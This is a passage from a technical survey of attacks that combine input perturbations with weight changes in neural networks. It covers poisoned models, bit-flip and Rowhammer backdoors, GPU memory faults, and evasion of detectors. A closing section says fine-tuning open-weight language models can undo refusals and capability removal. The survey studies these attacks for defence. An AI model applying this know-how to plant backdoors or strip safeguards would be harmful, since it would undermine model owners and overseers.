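His counterexample has three training examples with the same input, $x=1$. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, where the loss gradients from the two label-1 examples cancel the gradient from the third. Moving $x$ from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232, which is over 210 times the maximum rise of 0.000011 given by the certificate's formula.

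The slope of the loss, which the curvature-only estimate omits, matters in trained networks too. Opazo tested five CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 images, shifting the features just before the last layer by up to 0.3% of their length in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The loss rose by more than the curvature-only estimate for every network and image.

His corrected bound restores the slope. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $D$ is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors in the last layer, a feature change $d$ raises the loss by at most

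$$\|d\|_2\,\|g\|_2+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|_2^2.$$

In the counterexample, this bound gives 0.00232, almost exactly the true rise. Turning it into a guarantee for input pixels requires another bound, on how much the earlier layers can amplify an input change. The original bound also assumes fixed weights, since changing the last layer alters both $g$ and $D$, and changing an earlier layer alters the features.

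## Experiments: altered weights that make input attacks succeed

An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to preserve the network's ordinary accuracy, so that errors appear only on altered inputs. Joint PGD isn't designed to preserve that accuracy. Experiments on image classifiers show that an attacker can do so while flipping only a few bits or changing each weight by a few per cent. The experiments show less clearly whether the effects of the input and weight changes reinforce each other or simply add up.

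### A poisoned model and a perturbed input

Pang and colleagues study an attacker who supplies a poisoned model and later perturbs chosen inputs to it. For each target input $x$ in a set $T$, the attacker wants a particular wrong class $t_x$. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta'\in F_\delta(\theta)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in T}\left[\min_{x'\in B_{\varepsilon_x}(x)}L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),t_x\big)\right].$$

The loss here is low when the model outputs $t_x$, so both minimisations help the attacker. The set $F_\delta(\theta)$ is the behaviour-based budget from the definitions section.

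Pang and colleagues measure each attack in three ways. Efficacy is the confidence that the poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen class. Fidelity loss is the size of the input change. Specificity loss is the share of other inputs that the poisoned model classifies differently from the original model. No attack can be perfect on all three, because forcing an error requires changing the input or the model.

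They ran the attack on CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, and images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. The unaltered networks were 88% to 99% accurate. For each data set, they picked 1,000 test images as targets, assigned each a random wrong class, and used the remaining test images to measure side effects. The algorithm handles one target at a time, so it can fit the weight change to a single image.

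Each reported loss is a fraction of the loss from a one-sided attack that reaches the same confidence. A specificity loss of 1 therefore equals the drop in accuracy from an attack that changes only the model, which ranged from 0.11 to 3.83 percentage points. On the skin-lesion images that drop was about 1.6 points, so a specificity loss of 0.2 is roughly a third of a point, which few model owners would notice.

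### Leverage and amplification

Pang and colleagues found that a small increase in either the fidelity loss or the specificity loss greatly reduces the other, which they call the leverage effect. On traffic signs, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48 at the same confidence. On CIFAR-10, a specificity loss of 0.1 appears to have cut the fidelity loss by 0.37, but the paper mistakenly names the same loss twice when reporting this result.

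The amplification effect is the joint attack's gain in confidence over either attack alone at the same losses. Pang and colleagues describe the combined effect as "much greater than the sum of its parts". On skin lesions, the input attack alone reached a confidence of about 0.25 in the wrong diagnosis at a fidelity loss of 0.2, and the model attack alone reached about 0.4 at a specificity loss of 0.2. With both losses at 0.2, the joint attack reached more than 0.8.

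That is true of the confidences, but confidence is a poor scale for detecting an interaction, because the same rise in a class's score adds little confidence near 0 or 1 and a lot in between. The log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, avoid this distortion, and with two classes they equal the margin. Suppose the wrong diagnosis starts with a confidence of 0.02, or log-odds of −3.89. Raising the confidence to 0.25 takes a rise of 2.79 in the log-odds, and raising it to 0.4 takes 3.49. Adding both rises to the starting value gives log-odds of 2.39, or a confidence of 0.92.

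Plain addition would therefore predict a joint confidence above 0.8 for any starting confidence below about 5%. The calculation is rough because the published confidences are averages over many images. Still, the amplification result doesn't establish a cross term in the margin.

Pang and colleagues also report that the joint attack can reach full confidence, while neither one-sided attack exceeds 0.9 even at a loss of 1. The way loss is scaled may explain part of this difference. A loss of 1 is defined as the loss a one-sided attack needs to reach a chosen confidence, so a one-sided attack at that loss should reach about that confidence.

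### The geometric argument

The leverage effect also has a geometric explanation, which Pang and colleagues prove for an idealised two-class classifier. They assume that the boundary between the classes is flat near the target input and lies at a distance $h$ from it. An input attack moves the input across the boundary, while a model attack leaves the input in place and makes the boundary bulge out around it. Every other input inside the bulge changes class too.

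If the bulge is part of a sphere and inputs are spread evenly inside it, the specificity loss is proportional to the bulge's volume. When the attacker moves the input a fraction $z$ of the way, the bulge only has to reach a height of $(1-z)h$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a shallow bulge is proportional to its height raised to the power $(d+1)/2$. With $d=50$, moving the input 5% of the way leaves a fraction

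$$0.95^{25.5}\approx0.27$$

of the volume, so a 5% cost on one side saves 73% on the other. The proof shows that the relative saving exceeds the relative cost for every $z$ between 0 and 1.

In this argument, the input change covers part of the distance to the boundary and the boundary change covers the rest, so the two add up. A small model change can have a large effect because its size is measured by the volume it affects. The trade-off curve can therefore bend towards the origin without any cross term.

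The assumptions are too crude to predict the size of the effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and with $d=3{,}072$ the formula implies that a 5% move would remove practically all the side effects. The reduction measured on traffic signs would instead correspond to $d$ of about 25. Real images do fill only a small part of pixel space, but they aren't spread evenly in it, and a trained network's boundary may not be flat or spherical.

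### Retraining the poisoned model

An owner might try to clean a suspicious model with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues did this to their poisoned models, then attacked them with ordinary PGD and with the perturbed inputs they had optimised together with the poisoned weights. On skin lesions, PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time even at its largest budget, while the jointly optimised inputs succeeded close to 80% of the time.

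They write that the prepared inputs needed a perturbation two orders of magnitude smaller, but their table of maximum perturbations lists 0.03 for PGD and 0.001 for the joint attack on that data set, a factor of 30. The factor is 15 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on the ImageNet subset, and the two limits are the same on traffic signs.

The gap may be due more to a weak PGD attack than to the retrained network. If PGD attacked the same images with the same target classes, each prepared input was inside the much larger ball that PGD searched, yet PGD often failed to find it. The default setting was ten steps, which is few for attacking a network with defences. The low PGD figure would then overstate how robust the retrained model was. In either case, retraining left most of the planted errors in place, although it appeared to have worked on the standard test.

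### Weights that weaken the whole network

The attack by Yu and colleagues makes the network less robust on inputs in general rather than on a few chosen ones. The attack's adversarial rate is the share of accuracy it preserves multiplied by the share of robustness it destroys. They prove that weights with a high adversarial rate exist under certain conditions.

Their proof for a network with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs shows how the two changes can interact:

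1. Choose a direction $v$ perpendicular to the input $x$, with entries between −1 and 1 and a squared length of at least $d-1$.
2. Add $\varepsilon_wv$ or $-\varepsilon_wv$ to the incoming weights of each hidden unit. Since $v\cdot x=0$, the network's output at $x$ stays exactly the same.
3. Move the input by $\varepsilon_xv$. The altered weights now shift each unit's weighted sum by at least $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_w(d-1)$, and the signs in step 2 make every shift count against the correct class.

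The extra shift is a pure cross term. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon_x=8/255$ and $\varepsilon_w=0.001$, it is about 0.1 per unit. If enough units are active, their combined shift exceeds the margin. The same mechanism operates in the 10-dimensional classifier, where an attacker could lower nine idle weights without changing the score at $x$.

The theorem requires the hidden layer to be wider than a threshold that depends on a constant $c$, the smallest difference between two classes' last-layer weights across all units. Yu and colleagues argue that most networks can meet their conditions. At the usual random initialisation, however, $c$ shrinks faster than the number of units grows, so widening the layer doesn't help to satisfy this condition. A proof that used the sum of the differences instead of the smallest would avoid the problem.

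For deeper networks, the theorem estimates the distance to the nearest error as the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. Each layer's weight change is perpendicular to the values that the layer receives at $x$, so the margin stays the same and only the gradient changes. The proof averages the squared gradient length over every combination of plus and minus signs for these changes. This average is at least the original squared length plus a contribution from each layer, so at least one combination makes the squared length at least that large.

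More layers therefore allow a larger loss of robustness. Measured by the square of the estimated distance, an adversarial rate of at least $1-\rho$ is possible if the number of hidden layers satisfies

$$L\ge1+\frac{4(1-\rho)A}{\rho\,(\varepsilon_w\kappa)^2},$$

where $A$ is an upper limit on the squared gradient length of each class score and $\kappa$ combines lower limits on how strongly the layers respond. If $A=1$ and $\varepsilon_w\kappa=0.1$, a rate of 0.9 requires 3,601 layers. With half the weight budget, it requires about four times as many.

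The depth condition also assumes that every hidden unit is active at $x$, because the theorem needs a positive lower limit on the gradient and an inactive ReLU has a zero gradient. Trained ReLU networks normally have many inactive units. The conclusion is also about the estimated distance, which can shrink without an actual error moving closer. Another theorem covers a distribution of inputs under similar conditions. These results make the attack plausible for deep networks, but the evidence that it works on real ones comes from experiments.

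### Results on CIFAR-10

Yu and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained networks, VGG19 and ResNet56. Each weight could change by a fixed percentage of its own size, and they used the same altered weights for all images. In the table, robust accuracy means accuracy under PGD with an input budget of 8/255.

| Largest change to each weight | VGG19 accuracy | VGG19 robust accuracy | ResNet56 accuracy | ResNet56 robust accuracy |
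|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 80% | 45% | 83% | 49% |
| 2% | 78% | 38% | 84% | 39% |
| 4% | 77% | 30% | 85% | 27% |
| 6% | 76% | 22% | 86% | 14% |
| 8% | 76% | 10% | 87% | 6% |
| 10% | 77% | 8% | 87% | 1% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 78% | 34% | 81% | 45.5% |

At 10%, the adversarial rate is 0.79 for VGG19 and 0.98 for ResNet56, compared with 0.24 and 0.06 for random changes of the same size. This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies because it measures robust accuracy directly, uses a standard input budget and includes a random baseline.

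ResNet56 became more accurate on ordinary images as it lost its robustness. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy, so the attack may have partly undone that training. An owner who checked only accuracy on ordinary images would see an improvement, though running PGD on the altered network would reveal the loss of robustness.

Yu and colleagues consider VGG19 approximately safe against weight changes of up to 2%, because a change within that limit, shared by all images, reduced robust accuracy only from 45% to 38%. They also fitted a separate weight change, with the same 2% limit, to each of 100 images that had withstood ten-step PGD. VGG19 still classified all 100 correctly, but none of them remained robust.

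The effect of depth agrees with the theorem. With a limit of 4%, the adversarial rate rose from 0.32 for the original VGG19 to 0.53 for a version with 32 more layers. Versions up to 2.5 times as wide had rates between 0.26 and 0.30.

Another version of the attack swaps pairs of weights within a layer, which leaves the set of stored values unchanged. Swapping 1% of the pairs in ten of ResNet56's weight matrices cut robust accuracy from 49% to 26%, with 80% accuracy on clean images. The estimated distance to the nearest error, an indirect measure of robustness, fell only from 0.0194 to 0.0193, so such measures can fail to reflect a large drop in robust accuracy.

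### Bit flips and a robustness proxy

In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) searched for bit flips that weaken a defended network without reducing its accuracy by more than a set amount. They trained four small networks with TRADES, stored the weights as 8-bit numbers and simulated the flips in software. In LeNet-3, a digit classifier with 493,648 stored bits, 30 flips lowered their robustness measure by 59.9%.

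| Network and data | Bits flipped | Accuracy before and after | Robustness measure, undefended | Defended | Defended, after the flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LeNet-3, MNIST | 30 | 99.1%, 98.4% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
| FCN-2, MNIST | 49 | 89.4%, 89.0% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 71 | 79.8%, 78.9% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 101 | 72.6%, 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

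The measure is a proxy for the distance from an input to an error. It divides the margin, which is the gap between the two highest class confidences, by the length of the input vector and averages the result over the data. The actual distance also depends on how steeply the margin falls as the input changes, which the measure leaves out.

A harmless change can therefore have a large effect on the proxy. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2, which gives a confidence gap of 0.76. Dividing all its scores by four shrinks the margin to 0.5 and the gap to 0.24, a fall of 68%. This is within the experiment's range of 60% to 73%, yet the network still assigns every input to the same class, so its adversarial examples are unchanged.

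The published values also don't seem to fit the formula. An MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a typical length of about 9, so the average could hardly exceed 0.11, but the table gives 0.591 for LeNet-3. Ghavami and colleagues may have rescaled the inputs.

They do show a few images that the defended network classified correctly until they flipped the bits, so the flips did weaken the defense in at least some cases. They don't report robust accuracy, which would show how common such cases are. By their own measure, the altered networks still scored above the undefended ones. The result is good evidence that a few flips can reduce confidence while accuracy holds, but weaker evidence that they defeat adversarial training.

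### Backdoors as joint perturbations

A backdoor is a joint perturbation in which all attacked inputs share one trigger. The usual trigger is a small patch, which changes a few pixels by any amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. Such a patch lies far outside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, so a network can have high robust accuracy at that radius and still contain a backdoor.

Many backdoor attacks choose the trigger and the weights separately. TrojanNN, an attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2018, first tunes a trigger to excite selected neurons and then retrains the model. Retraining can change which neurons the trigger excites, so the trigger may not match the final weights well. Pang and colleagues optimised the trigger and the weights together. At the same trigger size and transparency, this raised the success rate by 39 percentage points in one traffic-sign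 setting and by 36 points in one CIFAR-10 setting.

Bit-flip backdoors change stored bits in a trained network so that it responds to a trigger in the input. *TBT* (2019) reports that flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in a ResNet-18 sent 92% of CIFAR-10 test images to a chosen class when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, accuracy was on par with the original network's. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* describes an attack that optimises the trigger and the flips jointly under a limit on the number of flips. On ImageNet, the attack needed an average of 3.4 flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18 for a success rate of 95.6%, and it lowered accuracy by 0.05 points. In the same comparison, the *TBT* method needed 605 flips and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

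The joint attack's results for different trigger sizes show how an input change can substitute for a weight change. The network is an 8-bit ResNet-20 with an original accuracy of 92.16% on CIFAR-10. Images in this dataset are 32 pixels wide. All figures are averages over ten target classes.

| Trigger, in pixels | Share of the image | Bits flipped | Accuracy without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
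|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 × 6 | 3.5% | 14.9 | 51.8% | 95.0% |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 9.6 | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 4.3 | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| 12 × 12 | 14.1% | 1.5 | 91.4% | 98.6% |
| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 0.4 | 92.0% | 99.8% |
| 16 × 16 | 25.0% | 0.1 | 92.2% | 99.99% |

The largest trigger needed an average of 0.1 flips over ten target classes, so at least nine of them required no weight change. This is essentially an input attack on the original network. The smallest trigger relies heavily on altered weights, and the resulting loss of ordinary accuracy would reveal the attack. The most dangerous attacks combine a medium-sized trigger with one or two flips, which leaves accuracy within a percentage point of the original.

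The same paper also describes an attack that makes the network misclassify one chosen, unaltered image. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, this attack took 7.4 flips on average, more than twice as many as the trigger attack needed to redirect nearly every image. On VGG-16, a wider network, it took fewer flips than the trigger attack (70 versus 165).

A visible patch might alert a person looking at the image. In *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022) replaced the patch with faint noise and slight shifts in pixel positions, and optimised both together with the bit flips in the weights. They report success comparable to or better than that of earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Separate hardware experiments address whether an attacker can produce the required flips in physical memory.

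### Defences that check only the input or only the model

Most defences against joint attacks examine only the input or only the model. Pang and colleagues tested two detectors that look for unusual inputs and one that looks for unusual curvature in the model's loss. An attacker who can make a smaller change to the input by making a larger one to the weights, or the reverse, can stay fairly inconspicuous to all three. On CIFAR-10, with a fidelity loss of 0.23, the input detectors caught 29% and 43% of attacks, and the curvature detector caught 29%.

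Running all three detectors would catch more attacks, about 71% if their misses were independent. The misses are unlikely to be independent, however, when one optimisation produced the whole attack. Running all three would also raise more false alarms. If each detector rejects 5% of legitimate inputs, together they would reject up to 15%.

Pang and colleagues therefore tried a detector that uses evidence from both the input and the model. It searches the model for a possible trigger and stamps that trigger on a clean image, then blends this image with each incoming one in several proportions. If the incoming image also carries a trigger, one of the two triggers dominates every blend and the model's uncertainty hardly varies, whereas without one the uncertainty depends on the proportions.

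Against an attack optimised to evade both underlying detectors, the combined detector outperformed the input-only one by less than 0.2 in F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. It did worse than the input-only detector against ordinary TrojanNN.

*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* tests two defences, both of which act only on the weights and don't check the incoming image for a trigger. On ImageNet, a training penalty that removes weights close to zero raised the number of bit flips the attack used from 3.4 to 64. The attack then also lowered accuracy by almost seven points, which makes it easier to notice. Doubling the network's width raised the number of flips only to 11.

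A basic joint check is to measure robust accuracy with the weights in use. Developers usually measure it once, after training, and a later weight change can make that result obsolete. For the attack by Yu and colleagues, a test of 100 images would easily reveal the fall from 45% to 8%, because its sampling error is about five points. Detecting the fall to 38% would take several hundred images. The test would have to include patches as well as small changes to every pixel. If memory can change during use, the owner would have to repeat the test.

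Averaging results over test images can't reveal that an attacker altered the weights for one particular input. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would, but a buyer whose supplier poisoned the model has no such copy.

A certificate computed from the weights in use offers some protection even then. If it proves that the received image keeps its class under every perturbation within the attacker's input budget, the unperturbed original must get the same class. An attack that leaves the original's prediction correct therefore can't succeed on that image, however the weights were altered. The protection doesn't cover perturbations larger than the certified distance, visible patches, or inputs that the altered network gets wrong without any perturbation.

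## Evidence from hardware and from open-weight language models

In a simulation, an attacker can edit any weight and feed the network any array of pixel values. In a real system, the attacker can flip only some of the bits in a memory chip, and an altered image has to pass through a sensor and any preprocessing before it reaches the network.

Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a traffic-sign classifier whose inputs and weights are both exposed, since an attacker might reach its camera and its memory. Their experiment covers only attacks on the input. Under attack, the correct class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes for about 10% of images, and smoothing the images before classification raised this top-5 accuracy to as much as 89%. However, the attacks did not account for the smoothing, and an attack that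 did would probably do better.

### Bit flips in physical memory

Most physical demonstrations use Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy use of one row of cells disturbs neighbouring rows. This lets one program flip bits in another program's data. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) counted such flips in 12 memory setups and, according to *GPUHammer*, simulated their effect on networks. In the simulation, one flip in a weight's exponent could reduce accuracy by up to 99%.

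Tol, Islam and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network while it was in a computer's memory (*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, 2021). Li, Meng and colleagues reduced the planned change to one bit of a full-precision network, with an average success rate of 99.6% (*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, 2025). Roy, Wang and colleagues designed their backdoor around the bit flips that a particular memory module produces, and tested it and the two earlier attacks on the same three modules (*ROBBIN*, 2026).

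*GPUHammer* demonstrated the first such flips on graphics cards in 2025. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a much stronger attack.

| Attack | Hardware | Bits flipped | Input change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tol and colleagues, 8-bit ResNet-20 | PC with DDR4 memory | 10 | Trigger | Accuracy falls from 91.8% to 89.0%; the trigger works on 92.7% of images |
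| Li and colleagues, full-precision ResNet-20, as retested by Roy and colleagues | The two most vulnerable of three DDR4 modules | 1 intended, plus unintended ones | Trigger | Accuracy falls from 90.2% to 77.7% and 64.2%; the trigger works on 83.2% and 66.7% |
| Roy and colleagues, 8-bit ResNet-20 | Three DDR4 modules | 70 to 86 | Trigger | Accuracy falls from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%; the trigger works on about 90% |
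| *GPUHammer*, five ImageNet classifiers | NVIDIA A6000 | 1 | None | Average accuracy falls from 71.3% to under 0.1% |
| Lin and colleagues, no network attacked | Four NVIDIA workstation cards | 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte | None | Crashes and unauthorised system privileges |

Three of these five attacks also changed the inputs, each using a single trigger for all images. They show that weight and input changes can be combined on real hardware. But none of the five used a separate small perturbation for each image, so they don't measure joint robustness as Tsai and colleagues define it.

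The graphics-card result depends on which bit flips. *GPUHammer* found eight flips in the memory it tested and tried four of them on networks with 16-bit weights. Two hit the highest exponent bit and destroyed the networks' accuracy, while the other two hit the fractional part of the weight and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Each result is the worst from 50 placements of the flip, although trying eight placements was usually enough to find one that ruined a network.

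### The weight changes that memory allows

A bit-count budget limits how many stored bits an attacker can flip, but not which ones. Tol and colleagues found that only about 0.036% of the cells in a 128-megabyte region of memory could flip. To change chosen bits, an attacker needs a 4-kilobyte physical page of memory in which the cells at those positions can flip. Tol and colleagues estimated that such a page almost always exists for one chosen bit, but that the probability falls to about 3% for two bits in the same page and about 0.003% for three.

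This restriction defeats attacks that looked efficient in simulation. The simulated backdoor attack *TBT* needed 44 flips in ResNet-20, all in one page, and its trigger worked on 95.4% of images. Only one of those flips was possible in the memory, and the success rate fell to 4.7%. Tol and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing at most one flip per page and spreading the changes across the network. On ImageNet, this took 1,475 flips in ResNet-50 and lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 68.9%, a drop that an owner would notice.

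Attacks on memory also flip bits that the attacker didn't choose. Tol and colleagues considered the effect of these extra flips small in 8-bit networks, but when Roy and colleagues retested the earlier method on an 8-bit VGG-16, its trigger worked on only about 63% of images. The one-bit attack was affected more, because an unintended flip in the exponent of a full-precision weight can do far more damage than the planned one. On one memory module, the attack cut VGG-16's accuracy from 93.3% to 52.5%. Roy and colleagues developed a competing method and used the same trigger size and position for every attack, so their retest may understate how well each attack works with its own best settings.

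The definition that fits this case uses one set of weight changes, limited to those a particular chip permits, and the same trigger for every input. Certifying robustness under this definition for one chip would give little assurance about another. Roy and colleagues found usable weak cells in 7% of the pages of one module and 61% of the pages of another.

A shared trigger also makes checking harder. Robustness certification tests whether any allowed change to one image causes an error, while a backdoor check tests whether a single trigger works on every input in a set. Wurm proves that, for triggers built from a finite set of values, the backdoor check belongs to a higher complexity class than robustness certification. Unless the standard hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, no short series of robustness checks can replace the backdoor check.

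### How much the flips add to the trigger

A high success rate may be partly due to the trigger alone, so measuring the effect of the altered weights requires testing the trigger without them. Roy and colleagues provide this missing comparison for ResNet-20 on one module. Without any weight change, their trigger, a patch covering about 10% of the image, caused the 8-bit network to assign 62% of images to the chosen class and the full-precision network to assign 49%. With the bit flips, the rates were 95% and 90%.

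The effect of the flips alone is harder to determine. Accuracy without the trigger was 86% and 85%, so the flips can have caused at most about 17% of the images from other classes to be classified as the attacker's class. The separate effects of the flips and the trigger would add up to at most 79% for the 8-bit network and 66% for the other, well below the measured success rates. As with the joint attacks of Pang and colleagues, however, a success rate can exceed the sum even if the margin reductions simply add. Measuring average margins on clean and triggered images, with both the original and the altered weights, would show whether the reductions add.

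The one-bit attack is designed to rely on a cross term. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a last-layer weight of 0.75 that normally multiplies a hidden value of 0.1. Flipping one bit doubles the weight to 1.5, and the trigger raises the hidden value to 10.

| | Hidden value 0.1 | Hidden value 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight 0.75 | 0.075 | 7.5 |
| Weight 1.5 | 0.15 | 15 |

The entries are illustrative values, not measurements, of the weight's contribution to the score of the attacker's class. The flip alone adds 0.075, so ordinary accuracy hardly changes. The trigger alone adds 7.425. Together they add 14.925, almost half of which is the product of the two changes.

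### Protections against memory faults

Roy and colleagues propose keeping the weights out of memory pages known to be weak. In their test, this restored ordinary accuracy to 91% and removed everything the flips had added. The trigger still worked on 62% and 49% of images because protecting the weights does not stop changes to the input. The defence leaves little memory unused on a module where 7% of the pages are weak, but too much to be practical on one where 61% are.

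Reloading the model from disk also removes the flips, because they exist only in working memory. That helps the owner recover, but it can mislead an auditor who loads a fresh copy and finds nothing wrong.

Some defences fail when the attacker plans for them. Tol and colleagues tested a method that spreads the effect of a damaged weight over other weights. It cut the trigger's success rate in ResNet-32 from 91.5% to 32.9%, but the rate rose to 94.0% when they designed the attack around the defence. Networks with one-bit weights resisted the attack better because a smaller model occupies fewer memory pages, which leaves fewer chances to flip a bit. These networks were less accurate even before the attack, though.

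Error-correcting memory was the main protection for graphics cards. It repairs a single flipped bit in each small block of data. *GPUHammer* recommended it, although it slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. The attack produced no flips on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, which use different memory chips.

Lin and colleagues have since weakened the case for relying on error correction. With error correction off, they found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three, across four cards. Error correction can detect two flips in a block but can't repair them, and it can miss three. With it on, an A6000 had about one unrepairable error per hour, and each one made the card unusable until it was reset. They also obtained system privileges with error correction on. They didn't alter a model, but an attacker with full control of a machine could probably edit both the weights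 and the incoming images directly, in which case a limit on the number of bit flips would no longer describe the threat.

### Analog chips under input attack

In analog hardware, the weights deviate from their intended values even without an attacker, and the inputs may still be adversarial. Early results suggested that these deviations make attacks on the inputs less effective. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) simulated arrays of memory devices that multiply using currents and voltages. Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, imperfections in the arrays raised accuracy by up to 35% on CIFAR-10, 23% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet. However, the attacker in those tests calculated the perturbation on an ideal digital version of the network, and an attacker who modelled the hardware could get around the apparent protection.

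Noise in a chip can defeat a barely successful attack without making the network much safer. Suppose an attack stops as soon as it finds an error, at a margin of −0.01, and the noise shifts the margin with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chip then classifies the perturbed image correctly 46% of the time. If the budget allows the attacker to continue until the margin is −0.2, the chip is correct only about 2% of the time.

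Noise can reduce robustness even when a test shows no change. Suppose a linear classifier has 100 weights of size 0.1, and the input's coordinates have size 0.15 and the same signs as the weights. The margin is 1.5, and the worst input change within a budget of 0.1 per coordinate lowers it to 0.5. Suppose programming error then shifts each weight up or down by 0.2 at random.

- The input change calculated for the intended weights still leaves an average margin of 0.5, so the test reports no loss.
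- An attacker who has measured the chip's actual weights can lower the average margin to −0.5 and succeeds on more than 99% of such chips.

Analog chips therefore fit the definitions with random weight noise. An attacker may be able to measure programming error, so the relevant measure is the share of chips that withstand every input within the budget. For read noise, it is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all inputs within the budget. Some of the protection from read noise can be real because the attacker can't see the noise in advance.

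Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested adversarial robustness on a physical chip that stores weights in phase-change memory. The chip was more robust than a digital network, and some of the advantage remained when the attacker could run the attack on the chip. They attribute the robustness to a combination of noise that recurs at each evaluation and noise that doesn't.

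That is better evidence than a simulated attack on ideal weights, but noise also makes gradients harder to estimate, and an attacker can average over many runs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on making gradients hard to use. Better attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. A convincing test of an analog chip should increase the number of runs per gradient estimate until the attack stops improving.

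### Quantised networks under input attack

Rounding is easier to analyse because it happens once. After quantisation the network has one known set of weights, and anyone with the file can attack it directly. Ordinary robustness to input changes, applied to the quantised weights, is therefore the appropriate definition. Joint robustness becomes useful when a developer wants one certificate to cover several number formats or rounding rules.

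Testing the original network isn't a substitute for testing the rounded one, because rounding can change the weights. In the first layer of the small network from the background section, four-bit rounding leaves three weights unchanged but has to change the weight of 2 to either 1.8 or 2.2.

| First weight | Margin at the original input | Largest safe input budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 (trained) | 1.0 | 0.143 |
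| Rounded to 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.118 |
| Rounded to 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.167 |

At an input budget of 0.13, the trained network is safe, but rounding one of its parameters to 1.8 makes it unsafe. Rounding that parameter the other way makes the network more robust. Quantisation can therefore reduce or increase robustness, even in a network this small.

In larger networks the hidden values are often rounded too. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that conventional quantisation made networks more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. An input change grows as it passes through the layers. Once it is large enough to push a hidden value into the next rounding step, the rounding enlarges it further. They reduced the problem by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change.

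Rounding hidden values creates the same testing problem as noise. A rounded value stays constant over a small range and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and plain PGD cannot use it to find an attack. An attack that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients gives a fairer test.

### Open-weight language models

Anyone who downloads a language model's weights can both change them and write the prompts. They don't need to cause a memory fault and usually have no reason to hide the change. The main safety concern is that they could restore a harmful capability that the developer tried to remove, or remove a refusal that the developer trained in.

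People usually change a model's weights by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can change each weight very little. If each of 16 training steps moves a weight by at most 0.00001, the total change is at most 0.00016, or 0.8% of a typical weight of 0.02. But the user can train for more steps, and after 10,000 steps of that size the limit would be 0.1, five times the typical weight. Duan and colleagues define small, widespread weight attacks by a cap on the size of the change, but nobody can enforce such a cap on a downloaded model.

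With an unlimited weight budget joint robustness is impossible, because the user could replace the weights with those of a different model. A more useful limit is the effort involved. Let $R_C(\theta)$ be the set of weights that someone can reach from $\theta$ with resources $C$, such as a certain amount of computing time and training data. The joint requirement is then

$$f_{\theta'}(x')\in\text{Safe}\quad\text{for all }\theta'\in R_C(\theta)\text{ and all allowed prompts }x'.$$

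This resembles the problem that Wurm calls WSAFE, except that the weights no longer lie in separate intervals and a safe set of text answers is much harder to specify than a correct class. No existing method can certify such a property for a language model, so the evidence comes from attacks.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used weight changes as a way of learning about prompts. They took methods for removing harmful capabilities from language models and tested them with five attacks on the input and six that tampered with the weights or the internal activations. Their main results were:

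- A model's resistance to all these attacks depended on only a few underlying factors, so results for some attacks said a lot about the others.
- The success of tampering attacks predicted the success of input attacks that the researchers had held out, and it tended to be a conservative estimate, meaning that it erred on the side of too much risk.
- Fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer could undo the best removal methods.

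The second result is useful because testers cannot try every prompt, and prompt-based evaluations therefore give only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a small amount of fine-tuning restores a capability, the capability was probably still in the weights, and some untested prompt may elicit it.

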